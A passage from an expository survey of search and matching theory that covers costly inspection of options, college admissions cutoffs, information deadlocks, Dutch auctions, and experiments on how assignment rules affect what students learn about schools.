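| Cost of a visit | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Believed probability that it is good | 1/3 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Value if it is good | 7 | 9 | 3 |

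In each case the index of option 3 rises above that of option 2, so the student visits option 1, then option 3, and stops. We couldn't tell the three cases apart even with a complete record of her visits, but they differ in what they imply about how well off she is. If the visit costs less or her belief is more hopeful, she has found an option that was already worth 7 to students like her. In the last case, she likes the option more than the earlier student would have.

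If students' beliefs before a visit were accurate, learning from the visit should leave their average valuation unchanged, whereas a change of taste can shift it. Before a visit, a student expects option 3 to be worth 2.33. Afterwards she knows that it is worth 7 or 0, but the average over many students should still be 2.33. If students who have visited value it at 4 on average, then either they were too pessimistic beforehand or the visit changed what they like. One way to try to tell which is to give other students the same facts without the visit. If their estimates rise just as much, the facts probably account for the change. If not, the answer remains unclear, because a visit may convey things that a written report leaves out.

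### Experiences that change what one values

Every model in this section gives each option a value that exists before the person discovers it. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some of life's biggest decisions don't fit this assumption. Her main example is having a first child. People can't know what being a parent will be like for them until they have a child, and having one may change what they care about most.

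Not knowing what an experience will be like is only a limited problem for these models, because Weitzman's rule needs only the probabilities of different values, and the student could estimate those from what has happened to other people. Paul replies that other people's reports may not tell her how she in particular would value the experience. That is a fair worry, but it is a matter of degree, and it seems much weaker for choosing a university than for becoming a parent. In cases like parenthood, the models do lose the option of inspecting before choosing, so a person can only take the option unseen or leave it.

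A change in values is more serious. Suppose a student now values a quiet job at 6 and a demanding one at 2, but knows that a few years in the demanding job would lead her to value it at 7 and the quiet one at 3. She has nothing left to find out. She should take the quiet job according to her present values, but the demanding one according to the values she would acquire. The equation for the reservation index can't settle which job she should take because it requires a single value for each option.

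In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew tries to supply one by taking a weighted average of the values a person holds at different times. If the later values get a weight of w, the demanding job is worth 2 + 5w and the quiet job, which doesn't change her, is still worth 6, so she should take the demanding job if w is above 0.8. She could then apply Weitzman's rule to these averages, but the answer depends on w, and she can't learn what w should be by searching. Paul suggests that people can choose such an experience to discover who they will become, which gives the discovery a value of its own instead of treating it only as a cost.

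The same difficulty can arise on a smaller scale when an inspection is long enough to change what a person prefers, as a summer internship or a trial term might be. A student who comes to like laboratory work during an internship may have discovered an existing taste or acquired a new one. The bandit algorithms for changing preferences don't cover the second possibility, because in those models rewards change regardless of what the player does, whereas here the sampling itself would change the reward.

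## What happens when each person's investigation depends on everyone else's?

The student in the last section already had her offers, but most students have to decide which colleges to investigate before they know where they will be admitted. Admission depends on what other students choose, and those students may also be waiting to find out which colleges will admit them.

Immorlica and colleagues study this problem in a model of college admissions. Colleges have limited places and rank students by a known priority, such as an exam score. Students know how likely each college is to suit them, but have to pay to find out whether it does. Their tastes are independent, so students learn nothing about a college's quality from each other's choices, which affect them only by using up places.

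A college's cutoff is the lowest priority among the students it admits, or zero if it has unfilled places. A student's budget set is the set of colleges whose cutoffs she meets. Because tastes are independent, her budget set is all she needs to know about the rest of the market.

### Stable outcomes that waste effort

An outcome in this model consists of a matching and a record of which colleges each student has inspected. It is stable if every student is matched to the best college in her budget set, judging by what she knows, and doesn't want to inspect any more colleges in that set.

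If every student inspects every college and a platform then runs deferred acceptance, the outcome is stable, but many of the inspections don't affect where anyone ends up. Immorlica and colleagues therefore define a regret-free stable outcome as a stable outcome in which every student has inspected exactly the colleges she would have inspected if she had known her budget set from the start. ("Regret" here means having inspected the wrong colleges, not cumulative loss.) No student could then have expected to do better by waiting for everyone else to settle before she inspected any colleges, though she may still have inspected one that doesn't suit her.

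In the earlier example with three colleges, a student pays 2 for each visit. Colleges 1, 2 and 3 suit her with probabilities 1/2, 1/2 and 1/3, and are worth 8, 6 and 7 to her if they do. If all three would admit her, she should visit them in the order 1, 2, 3.

She can waste effort in two ways. If college 1 wouldn't admit her, visiting it lowers her payoff by 2. If it would admit her and she visits college 2 first, she may be inspecting a fallback she doesn't need. This second mistake lowers her expected payoff by only 0.5, because college 2 may turn out to be good enough that she doesn't need to visit college 1. So if she has to make one visit before she hears from college 1, she should visit college 1 only if her chance of admission there is above 80 per cent.

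### Finding the cutoffs

Suppose there are 3,600 students like this one. Each college has room for 600 of them, and all three colleges rank the students the same way. We can find the regret-free stable outcome by filling the colleges in order of their indices.

Every student who can enter college 1 visits it first, and half of them like it. College 1 fills its places from the top 1,200 students, so its cutoff is two-thirds of the way up the ranking. Of the other 600 students in this group, 300 like college 2. Students just below the group visit college 2 first and half of them like it, so college 2 fills its other 300 places from the next 600 students, and its cutoff is halfway up the ranking. College 3 gets 100 students from the top 1,200 and 100 from the next 600. A third of the students below them like it, so it fills its last 400 places from the next 1,200 students, and its cutoff is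 one-sixth of the way up.

| Students by priority | Budget set | Choose 1 | Choose 2 | Choose 3 | Visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1,200 | 1, 2, 3 | 600 | 300 | 100 | 2,100 |
| Next 600 | 2, 3 | – | 300 | 100 | 900 |
| Next 1,200 | 3 | – | – | 400 | 1,200 |
| Last 600 | None | – | – | – | 0 |

Now suppose that everyone visits all three colleges. The cutoff for college 1 is still 2/3. Among the top 1,200 students, 200 choose college 2 and 200 choose college 3. Below them, a third of students choose college 3 because they like it, and another third choose college 2 because they like it and don't like college 3. Each college needs 1,200 of these students to fill its remaining 400 places, so both cutoffs are 1/3. (The formula printed in the paper counts only students who dislike college 1, even where college 1 wouldn't admit them. That would leave 200 places empty at each of the other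 two colleges.)

Both outcomes fill all 1,800 places with students who like their college, and the matches in each are worth 12,600 in total. But the second takes 10,800 visits instead of 4,200. Once the visits are counted, it leaves the students 9,000 worse off as a group than if they had stayed at home, whereas in the regret-free outcome they gain 4,200.

### Why a regret-free outcome exists

Cutoffs work like prices in this calculation. They determine which colleges each student can attend, and she searches among those. Immorlica and colleagues call cutoffs market-clearing if no college attracts more students than it has places for and every college with a cutoff above zero is full. They prove that the regret-free stable outcomes are exactly those that market-clearing cutoffs produce.

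If students search optimally given market-clearing cutoffs, each has inspected the right colleges and taken the best one, so nobody wants to move or inspect more, and the outcome is regret-free stable. Conversely, in any regret-free stable outcome, the lowest priority each college admits can serve as its cutoff. Students have searched and chosen as they would if those cutoffs had been announced in advance, so the cutoffs clear the market.

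Market-clearing cutoffs always exist in the search model. As the last section explained, a student who follows Weitzman's rule chooses as if she ranked colleges by their capped values, no matter which colleges admit her. The market therefore has the same cutoffs as an ordinary market in which students already know these rankings, and an ordinary market always has a stable matching. If there are several regret-free stable outcomes, every student's expected payoff is highest in the same one. Large markets usually have only one such outcome.

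The argument also covers other kinds of search, as long as a new offer never makes a student switch from one old offer to another. It doesn't cover a student who learns about two colleges in the same city from a single trip, although Immorlica and colleagues suspect that regret-free outcomes usually exist in such cases too.

But knowing that the cutoffs exist doesn't give a platform a way to find them, since students can't report their capped values in advance.

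### Two applicants who each wait for the other

Immorlica, Kanoria and Lu, in *In Which Matching Markets do Costly Compatibility Inspections Lead to a Deadlock?*, illustrate the difficulty with two applicants, Alice and Bob, and two universities with one place each. Alice has an offer from Caltech but would rather go to MIT. Bob has an offer from MIT but would rather go to Caltech. Neither has checked whether either university would suit them.

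MIT will have room for Alice only if Bob turns it down. Bob will turn it down if he can go to Caltech and likes it, but Caltech will have room for him only if Alice turns it down, which depends on whether she can go to MIT. If Alice visits MIT now, Bob may take the place there, and if she visits Caltech, she may be inspecting a fallback she doesn't need. Alice and Bob would each rather wait, so they are in an information deadlock.

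Someone could go first, but they might waste the trip. Suppose Bob visits Caltech, and each university suits each applicant independently with probability 1/2. His trip is wasted if Alice ends up taking the Caltech place, which happens in 5 cases out of 16.

The problem remains even if Alice and Bob truthfully report everything they know and visit any university they are told to. A platform still can't choose whom to send first without risking a wasted trip, because whether one visit is worthwhile depends on the result of another.

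### What the impossibility result assumes

Immorlica and colleagues prove that no procedure can guarantee a regret-free stable outcome, however many rounds of messages it uses. The theorem has three main premises.

- **No outside information.** The platform starts out knowing only how many places each college has. It has no data on which colleges students chose in earlier years.
- **A wide range of students.** The procedure has to work for every kind of student the search model allows. Some of them are stuck between two possible budget sets, like the student who should start with college 1 if it would admit her and with college 2 if it wouldn't.
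- **Unpredictable demand.** What students report before they inspect anything doesn't reveal how many will want each college. They can report their costs and reservation indices, but not the full probabilities of every value. In the model's infinitely large market, a platform with those probabilities could calculate demand without a single visit.

The proof uses three groups of students arranged in a circle. Each group is guaranteed admission to two colleges, but can enter the third only if the other two groups leave room there. Before anyone inspects a college, the platform can't distinguish between several versions of this market. No matter which group inspects first or which college its members inspect, their choice is wrong in one of these versions.

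The theorem also shows that, under any procedure, a fixed share of students must inspect the wrong colleges in some market. But in the proof that share is under 1 per cent, so a procedure could still come close to the ideal.

Relaxing the second premise can remove the deadlock. If all colleges rank students the same way, the platform can let the highest-ranked students investigate and choose first, because nobody else can take their places. It then tells the next group which places are left. If students want to visit every college that would admit them, colleges can make offers in rounds, starting with the students they rank highest. Students visit each college that makes them an offer and keep the best offer. Offers in rounds don't help the student in the three-college example, because she can't tell from college 2's offer whether to visit college 1 first.

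Procedures that collect rankings only once do much worse. In another example by Immorlica and colleagues, ten colleges each have room for a tenth of the students, and all rank the students in the same order. The top tenth of students all want the same college, but the rest don't know which one, and would be willing to inspect every college that would admit them. If they have to inspect colleges and submit their rankings before finding out which college the top tenth want, on average at least 81 per cent of all students inspect the wrong set of colleges.

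Practice rounds don't fully solve this either. Brazil's university admissions system runs several trial assignments before the final one. These are useful only if students have already investigated their options, but each student would rather see the trial results before investigating.

### How common are deadlocks?

Immorlica, Kanoria and Lu study large random markets with N players and K arms, in which both sides need to inspect a match before agreeing to it. Each participant has a random ranking of the few partners they are considering. A pair inspects only when each is the other's favourite remaining option, so a successful inspection always leads to a match. If the inspection fails, both move on to their next choice.

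It seems as if such a market should clear, since small circles like Alice and Bob's are rare when people choose from a large population at random. But as people move down their lists, chains of waiting people join up into longer ones. Suppose players consider d arms on average, which means that arms consider dN/K players on average. A player with an offer waits for the arms she likes better, about d/2 of them. Each of those arms waits for about half of its own list. The chain of waiting can continue indefinitely if

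(d/2) × (dN/(2K)) > 1.

With equal numbers on each side, this happens once people consider more than two partners on average.

This condition applies to the extreme case in which every inspection would fail but nobody knows it. Immorlica, Kanoria and Lu prove that, above the threshold, a fixed share of people can remain stuck forever. They also prove that people remain stuck for a long time when some inspections succeed, and their simulations suggest that this is permanent. The threshold is then a little higher. Their conjectured formula puts it at about 2.4 partners on each side if 30 per cent of inspections succeed.

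Shorter lists reduce deadlock, but lists that are too short leave more people with nobody suitable. The number of matches is highest at the threshold. Deadlock also becomes less common when people agree more about who is desirable, or are willing to inspect several partners at once. These results assume that people never take a chance on a match that isn't guaranteed. In practice, deadlines and expiring offers force people to act, so deadlock is more likely to cause wasted visits than endless waiting.

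### Estimating the cutoffs

If a platform can estimate the market-clearing cutoffs, it can announce them before anyone investigates. Students then know their budget sets and can search efficiently. Immorlica and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate the cutoffs.

The simplest method is to use cutoffs from past years. If each year's students are a random draw from the same population, the number who want a college with 600 places in the example above will have a standard deviation of about 22, or 4 per cent. Using cutoffs from a single earlier year raises this to 5 per cent, because that year had its own random variation. With a tenth as many students and places, the 4 per cent would become about 12 per cent.

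The college has to absorb these errors by admitting a few more or fewer students than planned. An extra 22 students may be easy to fit into a lecture course but hard to fit into a laboratory. Averaging over years also doesn't help if a college suddenly becomes more popular.

Past cutoffs can also mislead because they depend on how students searched. Suppose everyone in the three-college market used to visit every college, so the old cutoffs were 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3. If the platform announces these cutoffs and students start to search efficiently, 900 students will want the 600 places at college 2, and only 300 will want college 3. The platform would have to adjust the cutoffs as it saw how students responded.

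A platform without past data could survey a random sample of students, but it can't just ask for their current rankings. Among students who can enter only colleges 2 and 3, half choose college 2 and a sixth choose college 3 if they search efficiently, but students who have visited both would choose each a third of the time. The platform therefore has to ask what each surveyed student would have chosen from every possible budget set if she had searched efficiently. To answer, a student in the example has to visit all three colleges, and everyone else benefits from her effort. Each student would prefer that someone else be surveyed, so the platform might have to pay for the visits.

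The third method starts with students whose budget sets don't depend on anyone else. In the example, the top 600 students can enter any college, so they can investigate without regret. Their choices help the platform predict what others will want, but only if the others have similar tastes. Immorlica and colleagues prove that this method can recover the exact cutoffs under a specific statistical model of tastes. It also requires some students who are sure to get into every college except one and to be rejected by that one. There are no such students if all colleges rank students the same way.

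### What admission systems already do

Immorlica and colleagues surveyed college admissions in the OECD countries and in the two most populous countries on each continent. Many systems publish information about applicants' chances, often as past cutoffs or online score calculators. This information is often easier to find than an explanation of how the system assigns places. Where the researchers could collect several years of cutoffs, the cutoffs were mostly stable.

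Most programmes at the University of Sydney come close to the proposed remedy. They publish cutoffs well before students apply and promise to admit everyone who meets them, so the university has to accommodate however many students enrol. Tel Aviv University publishes two thresholds for each programme. It guarantees a place to applicants above the upper one and rejects those below the lower one, while those in between have to wait. The gap between the thresholds narrows during the admission season. This system leaves some students uncertain, but the university needs less flexibility in the number of places.

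Such information is harder to provide where colleges judge essays, as in the United States, or where exam results arrive after students apply, as in the United Kingdom. The survey also doesn't show how much effort published cutoffs save. *Costly information acquisition in centralized matching markets* (Hakimov, Kübler and Pan, 2023) directly examines ways to stop students from investigating universities they can't get into.

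### Letting a falling price decide who looks first

When people can pay for what they want, a price can coordinate their investigations. Kleinberg and colleagues study the sale of a single item, such as a company, to buyers who must each pay to investigate it before buying.

In a sealed-bid auction, buyers have to decide whether to investigate before they know whether anyone else wants the item. Suppose the item is worth a very large amount M to each buyer with probability 1/M and nothing otherwise, and that investigating costs 0.9. With enough buyers, the best plan is for them to investigate one at a time until someone finds the item valuable. If they all have to decide at once, several may find it valuable or none may. Even the best simultaneous auction achieves only about 5 per cent of the possible gain.

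An ascending auction can fail as well. A buyer who investigates early doesn't know how high the price will go, while one who waits may find the price already too high to justify investigating.

In a Dutch auction, the price starts high and falls until someone buys. A buyer has no reason to investigate while the price is above her reservation index. Once the price is low enough, she can investigate knowing that she can buy at the current price. If the item is worth more to her than her index, she buys it immediately, and buyers who were waiting for a lower price never have to investigate.

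Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the auction gives the same results as if every buyer had known her capped value from the start. When buyers are alike before they investigate and bid in the same way, it achieves the largest possible total gain. In general, it achieves at least 63 per cent of that gain. If buyers can also buy without investigating, the guarantee drops to 32 per cent, because a buyer may investigate when she should have waited for a low price and bought the item unseen.

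The Dutch auction's practical advantage may be much smaller than these extreme cases suggest. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated the sale of a start-up to five possible buyers, with investigation costs averaging a third of the company's value. A sealed-bid auction lost about 3 per cent of the possible gain, and a Dutch auction lost 0.01 per cent. In a simulation based on American timber auctions, the losses were 2.5 and 0.02 per cent. The sealed-bid auction lost as much as half the possible gain only when there were 20 buyers, investigation was very costly and buyers had little information beforehand.

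The method extends to several different items, with a single falling price for all of them. Each buyer wants one item and can claim any that is still available at the current price. This achieves at least 43 per cent of the largest possible gain. Kleinberg and colleagues knew of no fast method that guarantees more than half, even for a planner who knows everything the buyers know at the start.

They also propose a version for hiring, in which employers post bids, workers post the wages they would accept, and the pairs with the most to gain match first. They haven't proved any guarantee for it. All these results assume that an investigation takes no time. If each one takes a day, as a job interview might, having hundreds of people investigate one after another would take too long.

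Colleges can't usually auction places or dormitory rooms. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that students could instead choose rooms in turn, so that each student knows what is left before visiting any. If that takes too long, a college can let students choose in groups. Each student still has a fair idea of which rooms are worth visiting.

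## Which assignment rules give people good reason to learn?

Learning your own preferences is worthwhile only if you can act on what you learn. A student choosing from the rooms that are left is sure to get the one she picks. Under other rules, she may learn which room she prefers and still not get it.

*Serial dictatorship* (Bade, 2015) illustrates this with two people, here called Ann and Ben. Ann owns house A and Ben owns house B. Each is equally likely to value house A at 8 or at 0, independently of the other, and both value house B at 2. Ben can learn his value for house A for free, but Ann has to pay 0.8 to learn hers.

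Suppose they swap houses only if both agree. If Ann learns nothing, she keeps house A, which is worth 4 to her on average. If she learns that it is worth 0, she will want to swap, but Ben agrees only half the time. Learning raises the average value of her house from 4 to 4.5, and that gain is smaller than the cost of learning. So she doesn't learn, they never swap, and Ben keeps a house worth 2.

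Now suppose Ann chooses first and Ben gets the other house. She can take house B whenever house A is worth 0 to her, so learning raises her average from 4 to 5, or 4.2 after subtracting the 0.8 cost of learning. Ben now gets house A half the time, which raises his average from 2 to 3. Both are better off, although their tastes and the cost of learning haven't changed.

### Why only a fixed order passes Bade's test

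The swapping rule is the two-person case of a procedure called *top trading cycles*. Everyone starts with a house and points to the owner of the house they like best, who may be themselves. At least one circle always forms. Each person in a circle takes the house of the person they point to and leaves, and the others repeat the process with the remaining houses.

When people know their preferences, top trading cycles and serial dictatorship are both *strategy-proof*, meaning nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. They are also *non-bossy*, meaning nobody can change what someone else gets without changing their own assignment, and *Pareto-optimal*, meaning no other assignment would make someone better off without making anyone else worse off.

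Deferred acceptance is not "non-bossy", because a player can change what others get without changing its own match. In an earlier example, player p3 wrongly ranked a1 above a3 and still got a3, but its mistake kept p1 and p2 from getting their favourite arms.

Many rules meet all three conditions when people know their preferences, but Bade proves that only serial dictatorship with a fixed order does when people have to learn them. Pareto optimality now refers to average payoffs after the cost of learning. A rule fails if, for even one combination of tastes and costs, another strategy-proof, non-bossy rule would make someone better off and nobody worse off. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that trading is worse in every case.

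Under serial dictatorship, nobody can gain from a switch to another rule unless someone earlier in the order loses. The first person can have any house she likes, so she learns exactly as much as is worth her while, and no other rule can give her a higher payoff. Bade assumes that she has a single best plan, so any rule that gives her the same payoff must lead her to learn the same things and take the same house. The second person then faces the same choice as under serial dictatorship, and the same argument applies to her and to everyone after her.

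Bade shows that the other rules fail by starting with small examples and extending them to larger groups. Ann and Ben's case covers trading. Another example covers rules in which the first person's choice determines who chooses next. Suppose the first person is equally likely to take house A or house B, and person 2 chooses next if she takes A, while person 3 does if she takes B. Person 2 values A at 10 and B at 2, person 3 values A at 2 and B at 10, and both value the third house at 0. Each of them chooses second only when their favourite is gone, so they average 1 each. If they swapped turns, they would average 5 each.

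The timing of reports matters too. Suppose three people each value one house at 8 or 0, with equal probability, and the other two at 5 and 2. Each can pay 0.1 to learn their value for the uncertain house. If everyone reports at once, the second person in the order pays to learn about that house, even though the first person takes it half the time. If people choose in turn, the second person pays only when the house is still available. Serial dictatorship is still the only rule that passes when everyone has to report at once, but people sometimes pay to learn about a house they can't get.

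The theorem also requires people's tastes to be independent. Suppose two people always prefer different houses, but only one of them can find out who prefers which. Both do better if that person chooses first, because the house left over is the other's favourite. Serial dictatorship is therefore not Pareto-optimal when the other person chooses first.

### When equality matters

Serial dictatorship, in which people choose in turn, favours whoever goes first, and Pareto optimality does not limit that advantage. In *Learning Matters*, Harless and Manjunath (2018) compare it with top trading cycles using welfare measures that give weight to equality, and find that top trading cycles does better. In their model, learning is free but each person can learn the value of only one object, so people have to decide only which object to investigate. Hakimov and colleagues point out that the fairer outcome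 may not be Pareto-efficient.

The two results don't conflict, since they use different models and standards. The example of Ann and Ben's houses shows how trading can be fairer. If Ann's cost of learning falls from 0.8 to 0.4, she will learn her value under either rule.

| Rule | Ann | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap if both agree | 4.1 | 3.5 | 7.6 |
| Ann chooses first | 4.6 | 3 | 7.6 |
| Ben chooses first | 3 | 5 | 8 |

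Swapping gives the most equal payoffs. Letting Ben choose first gives the highest total, because Ann then has no reason to pay for information, but it leaves her with much less than Ben. At the original cost of 0.8, swapping gave Ann 4 and Ben 2. Both got less than when Ann chose first, and their payoffs were less equal. In this example, swapping is fairer only if it doesn't discourage Ann from learning.

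### Learning how much you like a school

Bade's theorem doesn't cover two rules that many school systems use. Deferred acceptance is bossy, and *immediate acceptance*, also known as the Boston mechanism, isn't strategy-proof. Under immediate acceptance, each school first considers only the students who ranked it first, and its offers are final. Any places left go to students who ranked it second, and so on. A student who ranks a popular school first and doesn't get in may find that her second choice is already full.

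In *Information acquisition and provision in school choice*, Chen and He (2021) work out what students have reason to learn under each rule. In their model, a lottery held after everyone has applied decides which students have priority.

| Is it worth learning… | Deferred acceptance | Immediate acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| which schools you prefer? | Yes | Yes |
| how strongly you prefer them? | No | Sometimes |
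| what other students prefer? | No | Sometimes |

Under deferred acceptance, a student does best by ranking the schools honestly, whatever the others do, so she only needs to know her own order of preference. Under immediate acceptance, she has to decide whether ranking her favourite school first is worth the risk. That depends on how much she would mind getting her second choice and on how many others are likely to compete for each school.

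Chen and He give an example with three students and three schools, each with one place. Everyone values the first school at 1 and the third at 0. Each student values the second school at 0.9 with probability 1/4, and otherwise at 0.1. Under deferred acceptance, they all submit the same ranking and a lottery determines their places, which gives them 0.43 each on average. Under immediate acceptance, students who value the second school at 0.9 rank it first, so it is more likely to go to one of them, and the average rises to 0.52.

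Learning about the other students can undo some of this gain. If two students know that they both value the second school at 0.9, each sometimes avoids it for fear of losing to the other, and the school may then go to the student who values it at 0.1. The loss here is tiny, but the example shows that information can help one student compete without helping the group.

The advantage of immediate acceptance can also disappear when information is costly. In another of Chen and He's examples, students average 0.629 under immediate acceptance and 0.623 under deferred acceptance if they know how much they like each school. If they know only how they rank the schools, immediate acceptance gives them 0.622, slightly less than deferred acceptance. In this example, every positive cost of learning preference strength that the paper considers is high enough to make deferred acceptance better.

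These results depend on the lottery. If students know their priority in advance, as when colleges use exam scores, they may want to learn about others' preferences even under deferred acceptance, to avoid investigating colleges that won't admit them.

### What people paid for information

In a companion paper with the same main title, Chen and He (2020) tested the theory on 288 people. Three students competed for one place at each of three schools. School A was worth 100 points and school C was worth nothing. School B was worth 110 points with probability 1/5 and 10 points otherwise, drawn independently for each student. The experiment measured how much students would pay to learn their own value for school B, or the other two students' values for it.

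Learning how much she values B helps a student much more under one rule than the other. Without this information, she should rank A first, since B is worth only 30 points to her on average. If she learns that B is worth 110 to her, ranking it first under deferred acceptance helps her only if she comes first in the lottery, and then she gains 10 points. The information is therefore worth 1/5 × 1/3 × 10, or about 0.67 points.

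Under immediate acceptance, if the other two students rank A first, she is certain to get B by ranking it first. If she also ranks A first, she has an equal chance of getting each school and averages 70 points. Knowing her value is therefore worth 1/5 × 40, or 8 points. This falls to as little as 5.2 points if the others also learn their values, because they may compete for B.

Chen and He measured how much people valued the information by asking for the highest price they would pay, up to 15 points. A computer then drew a random price, and people bought the information at that price if it was below their limit. Understating or overstating the limit could only hurt them.

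| Information | Rule | Predicted limit | Average limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own value | Immediate acceptance | 5.2 to 8 | 6.56 |
| Own value | Deferred acceptance | 0.67 | 4.44 |
| Others' values | Immediate acceptance | 0 to 0.24 | 4.51 |
| Others' values | Deferred acceptance | 0 | 2.21 |

As the theory predicts, people offered more under immediate acceptance than under deferred acceptance, and more for information about themselves than about others. But in every row except the first, they offered far more than the information was worth. Under deferred acceptance, they offered more than six times the predicted amount to learn their own value, and they offered money for facts about others that couldn't help them. Because 100 points were worth only one dollar, people may have been careless about a few cents.

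Chen and He also found that people who expected others to offer more offered more themselves, although the theory predicts no such effect under deferred acceptance and the opposite effect under immediate acceptance. They estimate that this tendency accounts for 51 to 71 per cent of the average offer, depending on the treatment. People may have copied each other or felt they had to keep up, or they may have assumed that others thought as they did.

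Curiosity accounts for another 21 to 32 per cent. Chen and He measured it by how much people would pay to learn the result of a lottery after they knew their winnings. Paying out of curiosity is a mistake only if people care solely about their earnings.

Some people overpaid for information, but about 15 per cent never offered to pay anything for it. When they got it for free, they used it as well as everyone else.

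Giving people free information about their own values raised their payoffs by 8.2 points a round under immediate acceptance and 4.3 under deferred acceptance. When they had to buy the information, they gained a net 2.3 points under immediate acceptance and had no significant net gain under deferred acceptance. Free information about other people's values made no significant difference under either rule.

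The gain from free information under deferred acceptance is much larger than the 0.67 points it is worth to one student, because a student who chooses B leaves A open for someone else. *Assignment mechanisms* (2021) finds that too few applicants acquire information under strategy-proof rules that use only rankings, although the people in this experiment were willing to pay too much for it.

### Choosing at once or in turn

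Hakimov and colleagues tested the timing difference from Bade's example in a larger market. Twelve students competed for two places at each of six universities, which all ranked them by exam score. In one treatment, students submitted their rankings at the same time. In another, they chose in turn, starting with the highest scorer, and could investigate after seeing which universities still had places. In a third, they submitted rankings at the same time but first saw average cutoffs from earlier sessions. Each treatment had 144 participants.

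A student earned 40 Australian dollars for a place at her favourite university, 34 for her second choice, and so on down to 10. She could pay to find out which of two universities she preferred, then pay the same again for each further university she wanted to rank. Each step cost 0.50 or 2.30 dollars. In half the rounds, everyone knew that three universities were better than the others, so students only had to learn the order within each group.

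For example, the top student in one of these rounds could pick one of the three better universities at random and get 34 dollars on average. One comparison would raise this to 38, and a second to 40. She should make both comparisons at the low cost but only one at the high cost. The lowest-ranked student should never investigate, because she gets whatever place is left.

Hakimov and colleagues prove that, if everyone investigates and chooses optimally, every student does at least as well choosing in turn as submitting rankings at the same time. A student is likely to have the same universities available either way, but when students choose in turn, she knows which they are before she spends anything on information. The proof doesn't depend on how students investigate. The table shows average payoffs in dollars, after subtracting the cost of information.

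| | At once | At once, with past cutoffs | In turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, low cost | 26.7 | 26.9 | 27.6 |
| Two groups, high cost | 25.0 | 26.1 | 26.2 |
| One group, low cost | 32.6 | 32.4 | 34.9 |
| One group, high cost | 24.1 | 26.7 | 27.9 |
| All rounds | 27.1 | 28.0 | 29.2 |

Students who chose in turn spent less on information and got better places than those who submitted rankings at the same time. The overall gain from choosing in turn was 2.1 dollars, about twice what the theory predicted. Average payoffs were 2.2 dollars below the optimum when students submitted rankings, but only 1.2 dollars below it when they chose in turn. So about half the gain came from knowing which universities were available, as in the theory, and the other half from making fewer costly mistakes.

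Some of the mistakes were in how much students investigated. They investigated too much at the high cost and, when submitting rankings at once, too little at the low cost. The second finding is weaker evidence of a bias, because most students at the low cost should have learned everything and so could only err by investigating too little.

Students also made mistakes after learning about the universities. Given what they had learned, 98.6 per cent made the best choice when choosing in turn, compared with 80.4 per cent when submitting rankings at the same time. Most ranking errors involved universities that students hadn't investigated. A student who has compared two of three universities should rank the third between them, since the better of the two is probably above average and the other below. Students who choose in turn don't need to work this out, because they can take the best available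 university they have investigated.

Past cutoffs helped students significantly only when information was expensive. They reduced spending on information but didn't get students better university places. Hakimov and colleagues had no exact prediction to test, because students who respond to cutoffs also change the competition for each university.

In a second experiment with 288 people, students could pay to learn exactly what a university was worth to them, from 0 to 30 dollars. Each investigation cost 1 or 1.50 dollars. By Weitzman's rule, a student choosing in turn should stop investigating once she finds a university worth at least 23 dollars at the lower cost, or 21 at the higher one. 66 per cent of students investigated the right amount when they chose in turn, compared with 43 per cent when they all submitted rankings at the same time. Choosing in turn again led to the highest payoffs,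 but past cutoffs had no significant effect on welfare.

Neither experiment accounted for the burden of waiting, which could be large in a national admissions system. Tunisia reduces the wait by dividing students into three groups based on grades, with each group submitting rankings after the previous one has finished. France uses a different sequential system, in which universities make offers over several weeks and students have two to five days to respond. The French system took too long in its first year because students had too much time to decide, but it now completes the main admissions within 50 days.

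## What should people know about their chances before they investigate?

Choosing in turn saves a student from investigating places that are already taken, but it may not be best for the students behind her. What she finds out affects which places are left for them, and she has no reason to consider that.

### Crowding into the school with the best reputation

Artemov's *Assignment mechanisms* gives an example in which five students choose in random order among three schools. Schools A and B have one place each, and school C has three. School A is worth 1 to everyone and school C is worth nothing. School B is worth 1.5 or −1 to each student, with equal probability, and students have to investigate to find out which.

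Students who haven't investigated all rank the schools A, B, C, because B is worth 0.25 on average. If nobody investigates, each student has a 20 per cent chance of getting A and a 20 per cent chance of getting B. If one student discovers that B is her favourite, she stops competing for A, so the other four each have a 25 per cent chance of A and a 15 per cent chance of B. Their average payoff rises from 0.25 to about 0.29, although they have learned nothing. If she had discovered that she disliked B, she would have left B free for someone else whenever A was already taken.

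Investigation can also hurt others once many students have done it. Suppose one student knows she likes B best, and two others know they prefer C to B. A fourth student then learns that she also likes B best. She gives up her claim on A, but A may now go to one of the two who prefer C to B and would otherwise have gone to C. One more student then competes seriously for B, and no one stops competing for it. The first student's average payoff falls from 0.80 to 0.70.

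In Artemov's main model, which has a very large number of students, the balance between these two effects depends on how many students change their minds. Suppose A and B each have room for 30 per cent of students, and C has room for everyone. Suppose also that a share x of all students have investigated and found B better than A, and an equal share have found B worse than C.

| x | A admits the top | B admits the top |
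|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 60% |
| 1/6 | 36% | 64.8% |
| 1/3 | 45% | 67.5% |
| 1/2 | 60% | 60% |

Until x reaches a third, more investigation makes both schools easier to get into. Beyond a third, it still makes A easier to get into but makes B harder. Artemov proves that if x is at most a third when students decide for themselves whether to investigate, fewer of them do so than would be best for the group, unless they all do. This condition is easy to meet. If B is equally likely to come first, second or third in a student's ranking, x can't exceed a third even when everyone investigates. In simulations with three to six schools, students investigated enough in fewer than 0.3 per cent of cases.

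The result depends on uninformed students all following the same public ranking. If families who know little choose the nearest school instead, there is less crowding to relieve.

Lee (2026), in *Preference Learning in School Choice Problems*, describes how this problem can reinforce itself under deferred acceptance when students share a public ranking of schools. Students risk nothing by listing the most reputable school first, so many do, and each student's chance of getting in falls. They then have less reason to find out whether they would prefer another school, so even more of them follow the public ranking.

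A school district could subsidise investigation, for example with information sessions or translated documents. In Artemov's model, a small tax on all students can pay for this and still leave everyone better off. The district could also tell students their place in the order before they investigate. Those at the bottom then don't waste effort, and the others know they can act on what they learn. No student in this model expects to do worse as a result.

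### Saying less about what is left

That last result doesn't hold in every market. *Strategic experimentation with random serial dictatorship* (Noda, 2022) shows that telling students exactly what remains available can lead them to investigate too little.

A small version of Noda's model has three students who choose in random order among three rooms. Two rooms are worth 8 and 5 to everyone. The third is worth either 10 or 0 to each student, with equal probability and independently across students, and visiting it lowers a student's payoff by 1.2.

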